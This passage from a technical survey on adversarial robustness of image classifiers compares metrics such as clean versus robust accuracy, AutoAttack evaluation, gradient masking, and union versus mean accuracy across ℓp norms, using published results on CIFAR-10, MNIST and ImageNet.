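More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution. It disappears only if p = 1, when the strong feature is always right. It is not known whether photographs contain robust features good enough to replace the fragile ones, but people recognise the objects easily, which suggests that they do. Tsipras and colleagues reply that current networks may still depend on fragile features, and would then lose accuracy if training removed them.

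In their experiments, the loss of clean accuracy depended on the dataset and the training budget. On MNIST, training against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 left clean accuracy unchanged at about 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% without a defence to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% as the training budget rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Adding clean images to each training batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by 5.15 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.37 points.

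### Evidence that the trade-off can be eased

The theorem limits what any classifier can do on that toy distribution. It doesn't show that existing image classifiers are close to such a limit, and several methods have improved one figure while reducing the other only slightly or not at all.

*MixedNUTS* combines two finished networks, an accurate one without a defence and a robust one, and trains neither. Bai and colleagues noticed that robust networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The method uses this in three steps:

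1. The accurate network puts its entire vote on one label.
2. A formula with three adjustable numbers transforms the robust network's scores, making its unsure answers less confident and its sure answers more so.
3. The final probabilities are a weighted average, with weight α (at least one half) on the robust network.

If the robust network's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities, is larger than (1 − α)/α, the accurate network can't change the combined prediction. When the robust network gets a clean image wrong, its margin is usually small, so the accurate network can correct the mistake. Under attack, the accurate network is nearly always wrong, but most of the robust network's correct answers have margins above the threshold, so the combined prediction is still correct. Bai and colleagues chose the settings for CIFAR so that 98.5% of those correct answers stayed above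 the threshold in a small sample.

On CIFAR-100, the combination raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points, from about 75% to 83%, and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points, to 41.80%. On ImageNet, it removed 12% of the clean errors and increased the robust errors by 2.6%. Bunzel found that *MixedNUTS* had the smallest gap to the best undefended model, 4.27 points, among the 98 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in *VanillaBench*.

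Some of the gain comes from outside the method. The accurate networks had extra training data, and the user has to run two large networks for every image. But Bai and colleagues also trained a single robust network as large as the pair, using the popular method TRADES, and it did no better than a smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The all-or-nothing vote in step 1 blocks the gradients that attacks need, so Bai and colleagues wrote attacks that work around it. With a weaker version of these attacks, the CIFAR-100 figure would have been 42.97%.

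Later work gets smaller gains from a single network. *Generalist++* trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and regularly averages their weights. Its CIFAR-10 network scored 91.03% clean and 52.91% robust, against 87.32% and 46.11% for ordinary adversarial training. That baseline looks weak, because *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured 87.49% and 50.96% for ordinary adversarial training on a similar network. Against those figures, the gain would be about 3.5 points clean and 2 points robust. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, *Generalist++* reports gains of 1.46 points clean and 0.92 points robust.

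*Robust Alignment* studies training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual attack budget is enough to change their label. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and it improved clean accuracy when the strength was chosen well. The resulting method also trains the network to respond smoothly to blends of attacked images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.77 points in clean accuracy and 1.20 points in accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. With a larger network, the gain in clean accuracy was 0.05 points, within the variation between runs.

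### Ranking by the sum

*S2O* ranks defences on this trade-off by C + R, as some earlier papers do. An image adds two points to the sum if the model classifies it correctly even under attack, one if the model is right only when the image is unaltered, and none if the model is wrong from the start. Half the sum is the accuracy a user would see if attackers altered half the images, which is a very high rate of attack for most uses.

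If attackers alter a share π of the images, the expected accuracy is (1 − π)C + πR, where C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. Readers can use this formula to check how far a ranking depends on weighting the two equally. On CIFAR-10, *S2O* compares a 2025 method by Waseda and Echizen (90.89% clean, 50.77% robust) with the same method plus its own regulariser (90.45% and 53.16%). The sums of clean and robust accuracy are 141.66 and 143.61. The regulariser lowers clean accuracy by 0.44 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.39 points, so it increases expected accuracy once attackers alter more than about 16% of the images.

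The sum is a worse measure on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracies are low. Ordinary adversarial training has a sum of 83.77 in *S2O*, and Waseda and Echizen's method has 96.70. The best undefended model in *VanillaBench* would score 96.08 even if it got every attacked image wrong. This comparison favours the undefended model because its architecture is stronger, but an undefended wide residual network similar to those in *S2O* would still score 80.75, only three points below adversarial training.

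*Robust Alignment* reports the plain mean, which ranks models exactly as the sum does, next to the harmonic mean, 2CR/(C + R). The harmonic mean is zero for a model with no robust accuracy, and it favours the lower of the two figures. At 83% clean and 50% robust, one robust point counts as much as about 2.8 clean points. The two scores therefore disagree about some older CIFAR-10 defences:

| Defence | Clean | Robust | Mean | Harmonic mean |
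|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+SWA (2021) | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94 | 62.56 |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% | 66.41 | 62.70 |

ReBAT has the higher expected accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 69% of the images. This calculation is unnecessary when one model has both higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack. For example, the version of *Robust Alignment* built on ReBAT beats ReBAT on both, with 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% accuracy under attack. Bunzel argues against combining the two accuracies because any single score hides information. A paper that ranks models by a single score should also report both accuracies and state the share of attacked images for which its ranking holds.

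## Measuring accuracy under one norm

A single-norm accuracy is only as good as the search for adversarial examples behind it.

### The procedure

Once the norm and budget are fixed, the measurement has four steps:

1. Classify the unaltered test images and count the mistakes as errors.
2. Run the first attack on the remaining images. An image is lost if the network mislabels a perturbed version of it, provided that the perturbation is within the budget and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
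3. Run the next attack on the surviving images, and continue until no attacks are left.
4. Divide the number of survivors by the number of all test images.

An image counts as correct only if every attack fails on it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend choosing the best attack for each image rather than the best attack overall. Tramèr and Boneh ran three ℓ1 attacks on an MNIST network trained against several norms. The network's accuracy was 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% under the individual attacks, but it classified only 53.9% of the images correctly under all three. Reporting the lowest of the three scores would have overstated its robustness by 8.5 percentage points.

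The result is still an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an image that survives every attack in the list may be vulnerable to another. One successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, so adding an attack to the list can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. Computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, and in practice it can't be done for large networks. Certification methods give a lower limit by proving that some images are safe, but their figures are often far below the true value.

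The limit applies only to the images tested. As an estimate for the full test set, a score of 60% on 1,000 randomly chosen images has a margin of error of about 3 points. Small differences between papers that used different samples therefore mean little.

### AutoAttack

Before 2020, most papers tested defences with PGD or a weaker attack, using settings that the defence's developers chose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to a fixed step size, a loss whose gradient can vanish, and too little variety among the attacks. AutoAttack addresses these problems with four attacks that need no tuning.

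The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size while maximising cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines later. Adjusting the step size during the attack catches networks that look robust only because the tester chose a bad one.

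The second attack runs the same search with a different loss. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit and written z, and converts the logits into probabilities p. For an image with the correct class y, the gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes, and a computer may round it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant can produce this state without making the network more robust. Croce and Hein showed this on one published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly all the gradient entries were zero and PGD achieved little until they divided the logits by a constant.

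They replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For example, suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 4. The DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or −1/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −1/3 but raises p_y from 0.88 to a value that a computer rounds to 1. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and makes nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class. These cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

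The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the largest loss within the budget. It also uses gradients, but it can succeed on images where maximising a loss gets stuck. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 altered versions of an image and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. It therefore serves as a check for gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for the attacks that depend on them.

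Croce and Hein compared the components of AutoAttack on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. They then ran the full ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

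### RobustBench and adapted attacks

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules, as Croce and colleagues set them out in 2021, exclude three kinds of defence:

- Networks whose gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round the pixel values first. Gradient-based attacks then have no direction to follow.
- Networks with a random component. Their answer to the same image can change between runs, and the randomness makes gradient estimates noisy.
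- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image before they answer, because computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences mostly make the usual attacks fail without making the network much more robust. They accept that the rules might bias the leaderboard against good ideas, and promise to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

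The 2021 leaderboards covered ℓ∞ and ℓ2, along with common corruptions such as blur, but not ℓ1. The organisers rerun AutoAttack themselves and also list any lower figure that another attack achieves. One model that met all the rules scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. In the original run, Square Attack had already removed more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with access to the gradients has more information and should normally do better than one without.

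A defence that breaks the rules, or works in a new way, needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. As Athalye and colleagues define it, the attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender later changes the defence, the old test no longer counts.

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and broke all of them, even though the original evaluations had tried to use adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the thirteen to show different defence strategies, so the results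 don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The results do show why a low success rate for AutoAttack against an unusual defence is weak evidence of robustness.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that the same cycle of new defences and successful attacks continues. It lists adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up, but notes that the protection does not transfer from one threat model to another.

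### Why ℓ1 needs its own attack

The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the input value with the largest gradient, because changing that value raises the loss most per unit of the budget. A hundred such PGD steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Tramèr and Boneh's faster variant, sparse ℓ1 descent (SLIDE), repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient and ignore values that can't move further because they are already at 0 or 1.
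2. Keep the values with the largest gradients, for example the top 1%, which is about 31 values on CIFAR-10.
3. Move all of them by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ℓ1 budget.

When the percentage was fixed during training, the network learned to resist changes to that many values but not ℓ1 attacks in general. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew the percentage at random for each attack, from 0.5% to 20%.

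Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found two remaining weaknesses in SLIDE and in the similar attack of Maini and colleagues. One is the projection, which first shrinks the perturbation to fit the ℓ1 budget and then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. This can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and the attack tries to add 0.6 and 0.4. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball reduces these changes to 0.35 and 0.15. Clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, because the pixel can't exceed 1, so the changes total only 0.25. The exact projection applies both limits together and allows changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the full budget.

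The other weakness is the fixed number of values changed per step. Since no pixel value can go below 0 or above 1, the steepest step moves the most sensitive value to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. For pixel values spread evenly over the range, a budget of 12 is enough to change more than 24 values on average, but the best number depends on the image and the gradient. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 version of APGD starts by changing a fifth of all values and reduces the number as the search proceeds. It can also search with three times the budget first, then twice the budget, and finally the real one.

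They combined this attack with ℓ1 versions of FAB and Square Attack to make an ℓ1 AutoAttack, and found that earlier papers had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. ℓ1 accuracies from 2019 and 2020 are therefore best treated as loose upper limits.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. An image counts as correct at every budget below d, the size of the smallest one found. A single run therefore gives an accuracy for every budget.

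Scionis and colleagues measured computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. They used 17 defences to decide how many queries each attack should get, and kept 13 others for testing. At the usual budgets, with 12,000 queries per image, the new ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 defences in ℓ2, on 20 in ℓ1 and on 13 in ℓ∞. The largest gain on a test defence was for an ImageNet network whose ℓ2 accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still stronger on the test defences, by 0.2 points on average.

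The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles can't give a faithful result for networks with masked gradients. It is sensible to run them alongside AutoAttack and keep the worst result for each image.

They also suggest a shortcut for comparing defences. If a new network does worse at every budget under 4,000 queries than an established one does under 12,000, the tester can reject the new network without running the remaining queries, because they would only lower its accuracy. This holds for their set of attacks, but a stronger attack might lower the established network's accuracy and reverse the ranking.

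### Gradient masking on MNIST

The best-documented case of misleading gradients comes from an adversarially trained network that was not designed to hide its gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained the MNIST architecture of Mądry and colleagues against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3. The network's ℓ∞ accuracy was 91.1%. They then attacked it with an ℓ1 budget of 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 2, using gradient-based attacks and attacks that use only the predicted label. The table compares this network with three others.

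| Trained against | ℓ1, gradients (SLIDE) | ℓ1, no gradients (Pointwise) | ℓ2, gradients (PGD) | ℓ2, no gradients (Boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| ℓ1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| ℓ2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| all three norms (MAX) | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% |

For the networks trained in ℓ1 or ℓ2, the gradient-based attacks are stronger, as expected. For the ℓ∞-trained network they are weaker, by 52 points in ℓ1 and 64 in ℓ2. A paper that used only PGD would have ranked this network above the ℓ2-trained one in ℓ2 accuracy, 78.1% to 74.7%. With all the ℓ2 attacks combined, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 11.3%, the ℓ2-trained one 71.8% and an undefended one 8.5%.

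The explanation is in the first layer, where nearly all the filters have tiny weights but three have a single large weight and work as threshold filters. These three compute ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)), where x is a pixel value and α is a positive constant. The output is zero for pixel values up to the threshold and rises steeply above it.

Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (background) or 1 (ink). An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a background pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower an ink pixel no further than 0.7, so almost no pixel crosses a threshold. Thresholding is therefore a real defence against ℓ∞ attacks. The loss is nearly flat but smooth, and PGD can still follow its gradient.

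An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker may change single pixels by much more than 0.3. The ℓ1 budget of 10 can push about 33 background pixels to the lower threshold, and the ℓ2 budget of 2 can push about 44. Crossing the threshold switches the filters on and can change the label. But at a pixel value of 0, the filter's output and slope are both zero, so the loss is locally flat and PGD has no gradient to indicate which pixels to raise. Gradient-free attacks are unaffected, and Tramèr and Boneh show examples where they succeeded in a direction at right angles to the one PGD had explored.

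Training against all three norms did not solve the problem. The last network in the table also learned threshold filters, which helped it against ℓ∞ attacks and hid its weakness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Training with strong gradient-based attacks can therefore lead a network to mask its gradients, because masking also lowers the training loss. The networks trained only in ℓ1 or ℓ2 could have lowered their loss in the same way, but their training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss and much greater robustness.

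### What one norm conceals

Even a reliable test in one norm shows little about accuracy in the others. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. It scored 92.0% on clean images and 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. When it also had to classify each image correctly under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), its accuracy fell to 16.4%. Gradient masking doesn't explain this fall, because SLIDE, a gradient-based attack, reduced accuracy to 19.4% on its own, while the gradient-free attack reduced it only to 52.7%. Accuracy fell much less for a network trained against ℓ1 attacks, from 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks to 53.1% when ℓ∞ attacks were added.

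*Auto-ART* reports a smaller fall for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, averaging 23.5 points between ℓ∞ accuracy and accuracy in each model's worst norm. Its author, Abhijit Talluri, copied the clean and ℓ∞ accuracies from the leaderboard in March 2026. He presents the fall as an experimental result but gives no table of the ten models' ℓ1 and ℓ2 accuracies. He lists four ℓ1 budgets, from 1 to 10, without stating which produced the figure. The *Auto-ART* code page doesn't show the missing results either.

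The paper also uses 23.5 points for two different gaps. The main text reports it as the fall in accuracy from ℓ∞ to the worst norm, and gives 11.2 points as the gap between the average and the worst norm. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst norm. The direction of the finding is plausible, but nobody can confirm its size from what Talluri published.

Scionis and colleagues did publish measurements for each norm, using 1,000 images per model. The table shows AutoAttack results for five of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks they tested, identified by first author. All five names also appear in Talluri's list, though sometimes for a different version of the network.

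| Network | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Fall from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 57.4 points |
| Rebuffi | 61.9% | 67.3% | 14.7% | 47.2 points |
| Pang | 62.5% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 54.0 points |
| Wang | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% | 56.5 points |
| Xu | 64.8% | 69.2% | 9.5% | 55.3 points |

The average drop is 54 points, more than twice Talluri's figure. A smaller ℓ1 budget or a weaker attack could explain the difference. The ℓ2 results give no sign of the ℓ1 weakness, since four of the five networks score higher under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. A paper that reported only ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the two norms on the RobustBench leaderboards, would therefore not show it.

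The drop in accuracy also varies too much to estimate from the ℓ∞ figure. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues tested two ℓ∞-trained networks that scored 45.2% and 51.3% under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 40, the first scored 8.6% and the second 40.9%.

### When a single norm is the right report

Testing in a single norm is enough when the claim is only about that norm. Some critics described the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues as overfitted to ℓ∞. Tramèr and Boneh call this somewhat unfair, because the network achieved the robustness it was trained for. Their theorem suggests that in some settings no classifier could have done better in both ℓ∞ and a second norm. RobustBench likewise tests each model under the threat model it was trained for.

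One norm is also the right choice for a controlled comparison, such as testing whether a new loss function improves ℓ∞ training. Extra norms would add computation without helping to answer that question. The same applies to comparing attacks, where the network is used only to test them.

The report becomes misleading when the authors shorten "ℓ∞ accuracy at 8/255" to "robust accuracy" in the abstract, or recommend the network for use against attackers who can choose their own perturbations. In those cases, at least one ℓ1 test should accompany the ℓ∞ figure. The test takes little compute if the network is weak against ℓ1 attacks, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has succeeded. On Wang's network, it needed about 6,700 queries per image in ℓ∞ and about 1,300 in ℓ1.

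## Computing union accuracy and the mean over norms

Union accuracy and the mean over norms both summarise single-norm results in one number. The mean can be calculated from the published accuracy for each norm, but union accuracy requires a record of which images failed under which norm. The two measures can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### The two formulas

Tramèr and Boneh define both figures as error rates. For a classifier f and one set S of allowed perturbations, the error rate under attack is

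R(f; S) = E(x, y) [ max over r in S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier mislabels the perturbed image and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 as soon as one allowed perturbation works, and E averages the result over all images. For several sets S1 to Sn, one for each norm and budget, the two error rates are

R_max = R(f; S1 ∪ … ∪ Sn)

R_avg = [ R(f; S1) + … + R(f; Sn) ] / n

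Union accuracy is 1 − R_max, and the mean over norms is 1 − R_avg.

The merged set in R_max contains every perturbation that at least one norm allows. An image is safe against the merged set exactly when it is safe against each norm's set, so a tester can attack in one norm at a time and combine the results. The merged set doesn't contain sums of perturbations, such as a little ℓ1 noise on top of a little ℓ∞ noise, unless the sum fits one of the budgets.

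### The image-by-image procedure

1. Fix the test images, the norms and the budgets. Classify the unaltered images, and mark every mistake as a failure in all norms.
2. For each norm, run all the attacks for that norm on every remaining image. The image passes if none of them succeeds.
3. Save the results in a grid with one row per image and one column per norm.
4. The share of passes in a column is the single-norm accuracy. The average of these shares is the mean over norms.
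5. The share of rows with a pass in every column is the union accuracy.

A tester who wants only union accuracy can stop attacking an image once any attack succeeds. This saves computation but leaves the results for later norms incomplete. If a script runs the ℓ∞ attack first and then runs the ℓ1 attack only on images still classified correctly, the share of all test images still correct at the end is the union accuracy for those two norms, not the ℓ1 accuracy.

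Each row also has to refer to the same image in every run. If the program shuffles the images between the ℓ∞ run and the ℓ1 run, both single-norm accuracies are still correct, but the union accuracy is wrong.

### Ten images, two models

Suppose that two models each classify ten images under attacks in three norms. The table lists the images that each model still gets right.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
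|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (50%) | 1, 2, 3, 4 (40%) |
| ℓ2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 (60%) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (50%) |
| ℓ1 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 (50%) | 1, 2, 3, 4 (40%) |
| Mean over norms | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Lowest single-norm accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Union | 1, 2, 3 (30%) | 1, 2, 3, 4 (40%) |

Model A leads by ten points in every norm, and therefore also on the mean and the lowest single-norm accuracy, but Model B leads by ten points on the union. Model A's extra passes are on images 4 to 8, and each of those images fails in at least one norm, so none of them counts towards the union. An attacker can use ℓ1 on image 4, ℓ2 on image 5 and ℓ∞ on images 6, 7 and 8.

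The mean over norms gives partial credit for images that pass only some of the tests. Under model A, image 4 passes two of the three tests and counts as two thirds of an image in the mean, while image 5 counts as one third. Union accuracy counts an image only if it passes all three tests.

The partial credit makes the mean sensitive to easy tests. Without the ℓ2 column, model A's mean would fall from 53.3% to 50%, but its union would stay at 30%. In Jiang and Singh's E-AT results for real networks, raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered union accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the mean over the three norms, computed from the same results, fell from 56.6% to 47.0%. Adding a norm with a small budget can therefore raise the mean, but an extra norm can only lower the union or leave it unchanged.

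### Which attacker each figure describes

Union accuracy measures how well a defence holds up against an attacker who chooses the norm separately for each image. This takes no special skill, because the attacker can try all the norms and keep whichever works. Tramèr and Boneh call the union the more natural measure for security and say the mean most clearly shows the trade-off between kinds of perturbation.

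The mean assumes that something other than the attacker's success determines the norm. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark for defences against many kinds of attack, describe a defender who knows how often each attack occurs. The expected accuracy is then a weighted average,

w1 × a1 + … + wn × an,

where a1 to an are the single-norm accuracies and w1 to wn are the frequencies, which add up to 1. The plain mean is the special case in which all norms are equally common.

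The weights given to the norms can decide which network is better. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 71.0% in ℓ∞ and 16.4% in ℓ1, and the one trained against ℓ1 attacks scored 53.4% in ℓ∞ and 66.2% in ℓ1. The ℓ∞-trained network has the higher expected accuracy only if fewer than about 26% of the attacks use ℓ1. A defender might estimate that share from past attacks, but the estimate will no longer hold once an attacker learns of the weakness and switches to ℓ1.

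The lowest single-norm accuracy is a model's accuracy against an attacker who picks the most damaging norm once and uses it on every image. Dai and colleagues define a worst-case error of this kind, the highest error rate that any one attack achieves over the whole dataset. In the example, model A classifies 50% of the images correctly against this attacker and 30% against the attacker who chooses a norm for each image.

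### Bounds on the union

The single-norm accuracies don't determine the union, but they limit it. Write them as shares a1 to an between 0 and 1, and call the union accuracy U. Then

max(0, a1 + … + an − (n − 1)) ≤ U ≤ lowest ai ≤ mean of the ai

U can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, so it can't exceed the mean over norms either.

The lower limit comes from counting failures:

1. An image that doesn't count towards U fails in at least one norm.
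2. The share of images that fail in norm i is 1 − ai.
3. Adding these shares gives n − (a1 + … + an). The sum counts an image more than once if it fails in several norms, so the true share of images with any failure is at most this large.
4. U is therefore at least 1 − n + (a1 + … + an). It also can't be negative.

These limits are called the Fréchet inequalities in probability theory, and they can't be tightened without further information. For single-norm accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, the union accuracy lies between 55% and 80%. With three norms, the lower limit is above zero only if the mean is above two thirds, which is higher than most CIFAR-10 defences reach at the usual budgets. The lower limit is zero for both models in the ten-image example, so readers can't tell from the single-norm columns alone which model has the higher union accuracy.

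Clean accuracy improves the lower limit, because images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack fail in every norm at once. If C is clean accuracy, the same counting among the correctly classified images gives

U ≥ a1 + … + an − (n − 1) × C

Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network with the MAX method described earlier. Its accuracy was 91.2% on clean images, 65.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and 62.5% under ℓ1 attacks. The first formula puts its union accuracy between 28.2% and 62.5%, and the second raises the lower bound to 37.0%. The measured union accuracy was 61.1%.

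### What the gap below the lowest figure shows

The gap between the lowest single-norm accuracy and the union is the share of images that withstand the hardest norm but fail in another. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, call this share the alignment error and write, for two norms,

union error = error in the harder norm + alignment error

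They describe two extremes. If the attacks in one norm break only images that the harder norm also breaks, the alignment error is zero and the union equals the lowest single-norm accuracy. If no image fails in both norms but every image fails in one of them, the union is zero, even though each single-norm accuracy might be 50%. (Their printed definition of alignment error requires only one harmless perturbation in the harder norm. The equation works only if all perturbations in that norm are harmless, as their description in words implies.)

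The four CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 or both are close to the first extreme. Their AVG method trains on all the attacks at once. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 and the ℓ1 budget was 2000/255.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union | Gap below the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 0.0 points |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% | 0.3 points |
| AVG | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% | 1.4 points |
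| MAX | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% | 1.4 points |

With two norms, these figures give the share of images that the network classified correctly under both kinds of attack, only one or neither. The MAX network classified 61.1% of the images correctly under both, 4.6% only under the ℓ∞ attacks and 1.4% only under the ℓ1 attacks. It failed on the other 32.9% in both norms, including the 8.8% that it misclassified without any attack. If failures in the two norms had been independent among the images it initially classified correctly, the union accuracy would have been about 45%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that most images resist either all the perturbations or none, and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

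The gap between the lowest single-norm accuracy and union accuracy shows only how much more accuracy is lost when attacks in the other norms are included. A small gap therefore doesn't indicate a good defence. The ℓ∞-trained network has no gap because its ℓ1 weakness is so severe that the ℓ∞ attacks break no inputs that the ℓ1 attacks don't already break. When the gap is large, the lowest single-norm accuracy seriously overstates robustness to an attacker who can switch norms.

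Two attacks can succeed on the same images even when few of their perturbations fit within both norm budgets. Jiang and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network with PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. All 9,984 of the ℓ∞ perturbations were outside the ℓ2 ball, and 98.95% of the ℓ2 perturbations were outside the ℓ∞ ball. They take this as evidence that training against one norm won't protect against the other. But PGD tends to use its whole budget, and a change of 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST image has an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, so the result is hardly surprising. It also doesn't measure union accuracy, which depends on whether the two attacks succeed on the same images.

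### The lowest single-norm accuracy as a metric

Some papers use the lowest single-norm accuracy as their main result. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, call it diversified ℓp robustness, or DLR. They define it as the lowest accuracy across copies of the whole dataset, each attacked under a different norm. They mention that one could take the worst case for each image instead, but write that the two versions "essentially measure the same quantity".

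Their own results show a difference. Their method, robust mode connectivity (RMC), takes two networks trained against different attacks and searches for a curve between their weights along which every network is robust to attacks in several norms. The full procedure repeats this search and picks a network from the final curve. A faster variant creates the starting networks by briefly retraining a single one. The table compares both versions with MSD on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255, 1 and 12. The means are computed from the other columns.

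| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Mean | Lowest (DLR) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 45.41% | 40.14% | 38.35% |
| RMC, full procedure | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 48.10% | 46.21% | 41.47% |
| RMC, faster variant | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 47.14% | 46.10% | 42.03% |

The full procedure beats the faster variant by 0.11 points in DLR and by almost a point on the mean, but trails it by 0.56 points on the union. Another training run might reverse differences this small. The comparison with MSD is more informative. RMC leads MSD by 6.07 points in DLR but by only 3.12 points on the union, because a larger share of the images that withstand RMC's hardest norm fail in another norm than is the case for MSD. An improvement in the lowest column can therefore shrink by about half against an attacker who switches norms.

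Wang and colleagues select the network with the highest DLR on the curve, but another network on it might have had higher union accuracy.

DLR also depends on which norms it includes. For a version of RMC trained only on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, Wang and colleagues report a DLR of 48.89%, higher than any in the table above, and explain that it covers only those two norms. The network's ℓ1 accuracy was 38.83%, which would also have been its DLR over all three norms. Its union accuracy was 36.86%.

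The metric's main advantage is that anyone can compute it from published columns. When a paper doesn't report union accuracy, the lowest single-norm accuracy is the best available upper limit on it, but shouldn't be read as an estimate.

### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

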